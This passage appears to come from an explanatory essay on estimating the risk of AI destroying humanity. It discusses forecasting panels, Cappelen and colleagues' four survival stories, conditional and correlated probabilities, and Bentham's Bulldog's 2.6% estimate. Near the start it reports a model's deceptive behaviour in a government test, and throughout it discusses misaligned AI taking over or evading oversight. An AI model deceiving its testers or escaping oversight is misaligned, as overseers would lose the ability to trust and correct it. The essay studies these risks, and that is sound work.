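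Nobody yet knows how accurate such forecasts are. McCaslin and colleagues report that many participants at first gave impossible combinations of probabilities. For example, if an event has a 50% chance of happening and would make the risk 10%, the overall risk cannot be below 5%. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers events less than two years away. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

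One condition from the interviews was that, by 2030, a leading company would publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced models, or an inquiry or panel would reach a similar conclusion. Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 behaved in the British government's test appears to meet this condition already. The superforecasters had said that such an event would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk, while the experts had expected to change theirs very little. The institute could now ask them again. Their answers would show whether people change their minds when they said they would, but not whether they were right about extinction.

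The institute's newer project is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covered the possibility that AI will greatly speed up its own development. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth survey was the first to repeat a question that the panel had answered in the initial survey in the summer of 2025. Repeating questions lets researchers see how expectations change as AI changes, which a single experiment cannot show.

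Precise numbers still need careful reading. The panel's first report gave a 23% chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI's progress, and the institute corrected the report. The difference is important because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and equally certain that those panelists would be wrong.

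A panel of this size could estimate each part of the rewritten accident claim twice a year. It would probably wait a long time for an accident that killed 1,000 people, so it would also need smaller, more frequent cases. After each serious AI incident, members could forecast whether a named regulator will issue a binding order within 90 days and whether the same kind of incident will happen again within a year. A few dozen such forecasts would show who is good at predicting how governments respond to AI, although governments may find it much easier to respond to small incidents than to agree to stop a race.

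## Combining several chances of survival into one estimate

A panel of forecasters could estimate every way in which conditions might change, and somebody would still have to combine the estimates into one figure. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues do this with four accounts of how humanity could survive advanced AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
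- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI does have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

The estimates cover the next few thousand years. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A technical plateau would save humanity whatever people did. The other three stories depend largely on human decisions, so hopes about changed conditions affect the estimate through those three.

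Each story has its own difficulties. A technical plateau might have to stop AI short of human ability, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. A ban has to overcome the race between developers. Alignment requires only that AI be indifferent to people, but an indifferent AI could still compete with them for resources. If it left for space without harming anyone, companies would resume work on one they could use. Oversight has to keep working for thousands of years, and even a 0.1% risk each year leaves about a 14% chance of surviving for 2,000 years.

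### Multiplying the chances of failure

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply four chances of failure:

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

T, C, A and O stand for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Each chance is conditional on every earlier story in the list having failed. The paper compares this to tossing as many as four weighted coins in turn, where a single head means everyone survives. The table gives the paper's main cases.

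| | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |

The preprint contains two slips. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, it gives the chance of destruction as 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), but the lower one should be 32% (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), since 24% would require a 30% chance of success for each story. The preprint also describes the strong optimist as thinking survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99%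 and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must still be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to bring the total risk down to 5% (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05).

Critics dispute the figures for individual stories. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people. Countries, for instance, have conflicting goals but seldom destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries deter each other because they are comparably strong, and people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that their arguments need only show that alignment is less likely, not that it is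 impossible.

### Stories that fail together

It is easy to multiply the wrong numbers. Suppose a technical plateau has a 50% chance, and the other three stories each succeed 80% of the time if a careful society develops AI and 20% of the time if a careless one does. If both kinds of society are equally likely, each story has a 50% chance of success overall. Multiplying the four 50% chances of failure then seems to give the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

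But all three stories fail in only 0.8% of careful societies (0.2³) and in 51.2% of careless ones (0.8³). The average is 26%. The chance of a technical plateau halves this, so the risk of destruction is 13%, more than twice the apparent figure.

Multiplying the chances of failure still works if each chance is conditional on the earlier failures. A failed ban is evidence that society is careless, and raises the probability that it is from 50% to 80%. Alignment then has a 32% chance of success. If alignment also fails, the probability that society is careless rises to 94%, and oversight has only a 24% chance of success. Multiplying the chances of the four failures gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 13%.

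The effect can be even larger. Someone who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist in the table are equally likely to be right also gives each story a 50% chance on average, but should put the risk at 33%, halfway between 66% and 0.01%.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the challenges to each story are structurally independent, although they accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. But a fierce race is a common cause of several challenges. It makes a ban harder to agree on, leaves less time for alignment research and gives companies a reason to release systems they cannot monitor.

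*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) points out another connection: people will probably use AI to oversee AI, which requires AI they can trust. Suppose someone gives oversight a 50% chance, and half of that comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, only 25% is left, and the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%. If a third of the original 50% depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the total is 10.4%. The correction is right only if the 50% was a general impression of oversight. An estimate that follows the rule already assumes that the ban and alignment have failed, so it should not be corrected again.

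Attempting one survival story can also lower the chances of later ones. Grossi imagines that a warning shot leads people to attempt a ban and AI research loses its funding, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mainly by improving itself. People then have outdated methods for controlling it. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working if nobody attempts a ban, which leaves a 25% risk. An attempted ban has a 30% chance of lasting, but lowers both other chances to 40% if it collapses. The risk is still about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the attempt hasn't reduced it. A temporary ban could instead improve the later chances if alignment researchers kept working while it lasted.

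### Risks that accumulate

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objects that the four stories fit sudden catastrophes better than the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes. People may keep building AI into connected institutions after it stops improving, so a technical plateau would not end the danger.

Vredenburgh adds that an accident is less likely to prompt a ban when risk accumulates, and gives banking as an example. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules.

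Cappelen and colleagues answer that their long time horizon covers such cases. If fairly weak AI destroyed humanity over several centuries, it was powerful enough to do so, and there was no technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the definitions consistent but changes the probability people should enter for a plateau. Suppose a moderate optimist enters 50% because AI may stop improving, but in a fifth of those cases existing AI would slowly destroy humanity unless something else prevented it. The correct figure is then 40%. If the other three survival stories work as well against slow destruction as against a sudden catastrophe, the total risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. If they offer no protection against slow destruction, the total risk is about 16%.

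Vredenburgh also doubts that governments would reach a ban through the precautionary principle, which roughly requires them to avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Each new AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even though a thousand systems that each add 0.01% create a total risk of almost 10%. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics, but they think a government applying the principle properly would also count the risk from later systems that each new one makes more likely.

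### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harms, who works at MIRI, checked with the blogger what each stage meant and then wrote a long reply.

| Stage | Chance that it saves humanity if the earlier stages have not |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could decide to seize power | 10% |
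| Ordinary training aligns nearly all such AIs | 70% |
| Better methods align them | 70% |
| People catch an AI doing something frightening, shut it down and ban such systems worldwide | 60% |
| Advanced AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the probabilities that each chance of survival fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he still considers a risk this large insane.

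Without the stage that relies on warnings, the total would be 6.5%. Bentham's Bulldog would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world with nothing in between. He told Harms that an AI's first murder or first long-running criminal enterprise might be enough of a warning. He also cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl, though that reaction was uneven.

Harms objects that too much has to go right at this stage. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then more or less permanently ban a technology that already exists. If each of these has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Harms thinks governments would be more likely to respond to something like an AI-made bioweapon by closing civilian projects and racing each other with state-run ones.

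Replacing 60% with a third raises the total from 2.6% to about 4.3%. But Harms reached that third by dividing the response into five requirements and giving each an 80% chance. The reply criticises this kind of reasoning, which makes almost any response look unlikely.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who list many stages often don't adjust their estimates enough for how they have assumed the earlier stages went. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look improbable. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and replied that he had explicitly assumed that the other stages failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true.

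Harms has a stronger case against the two alignment stages. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for trusting better methods include reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good behaviour, but ordinary training of this kind has already failed by that stage. Together, the two stages amount to 91% confidence in alignment (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Merging them, as Harms suggests, and giving alignment as a whole a 70% chance would produce a total of 8.6%. This changes the estimate more than the dispute over warnings does.

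The 2.6% also leaves out other routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI at 8%, which brings the total to roughly 10%. Harms adds that a single hostile system might be enough to cause disaster even if most were aligned, and that people could gradually lose power without any takeover.

Harms would use only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do, things might still go well. If somebody builds it and no warning averts disaster, Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 7.2% risk (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). That is the figure to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty, and most of the gap comes from Bentham's Bulldog's confidence in alignment.

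### Ways to survive and ways to fail

Leaving a survival story off the list makes the risk look too high. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) gives the example of a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. This story doesn't fall under a plateau, alignment or human oversight. If the list instead covers ways for AI to destroy humanity, leaving one out makes the risk look too low.

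Dung therefore proposes using both lists, with the survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and the destruction stories as a lower bound. Comparing the bounds can also reveal errors. If takeover, misuse and slow decline add up to a risk of at least 10%, but the survival stories put the risk at no more than 6.25%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and they are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. By analogy, someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons a friend might miss a party. If a fifth story had a 20% chance of success after the others failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk from 6.25% to 5%.

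Adding "anything else" to the list does not solve the problem. Grossi shows that giving unknown stories as a group a 50% chance would halve the estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if the group contained four stories, each with a 50% chance, the estimate would fall to 0.39%. Nobody has a good reason to choose one figure over the other, and Dung likewise thinks people cannot estimate the chance for a category without some idea of what is in it.

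The survival list gives an upper bound on the risk only if its probabilities are right. In the example of the careful and careless societies, multiplying the separate chances gives 6.25%, but the true risk is 13%. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, and ignoring a common cause makes it too low. Readers cannot tell from the total alone which error is larger.

The estimate also depends on how many stages someone divides survival into. Harms points out that someone who thinks a 99% chance of surviving each year alongside superintelligence sounds reasonable will end up with a 63% risk of destruction over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Dividing survival into requirements that must all be met tends to make it look unlikely, whereas Bentham's Bulldog divided it into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and this tends to make it look likely.

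Merging the stages and estimating again can expose inconsistent estimates. Someone who gives each of two alignment stages a 70% chance, but puts alignment as a whole at 80% rather than the 91% those figures imply, has contradicted themselves. They need to decide which overall figure they believe before multiplying it by others.
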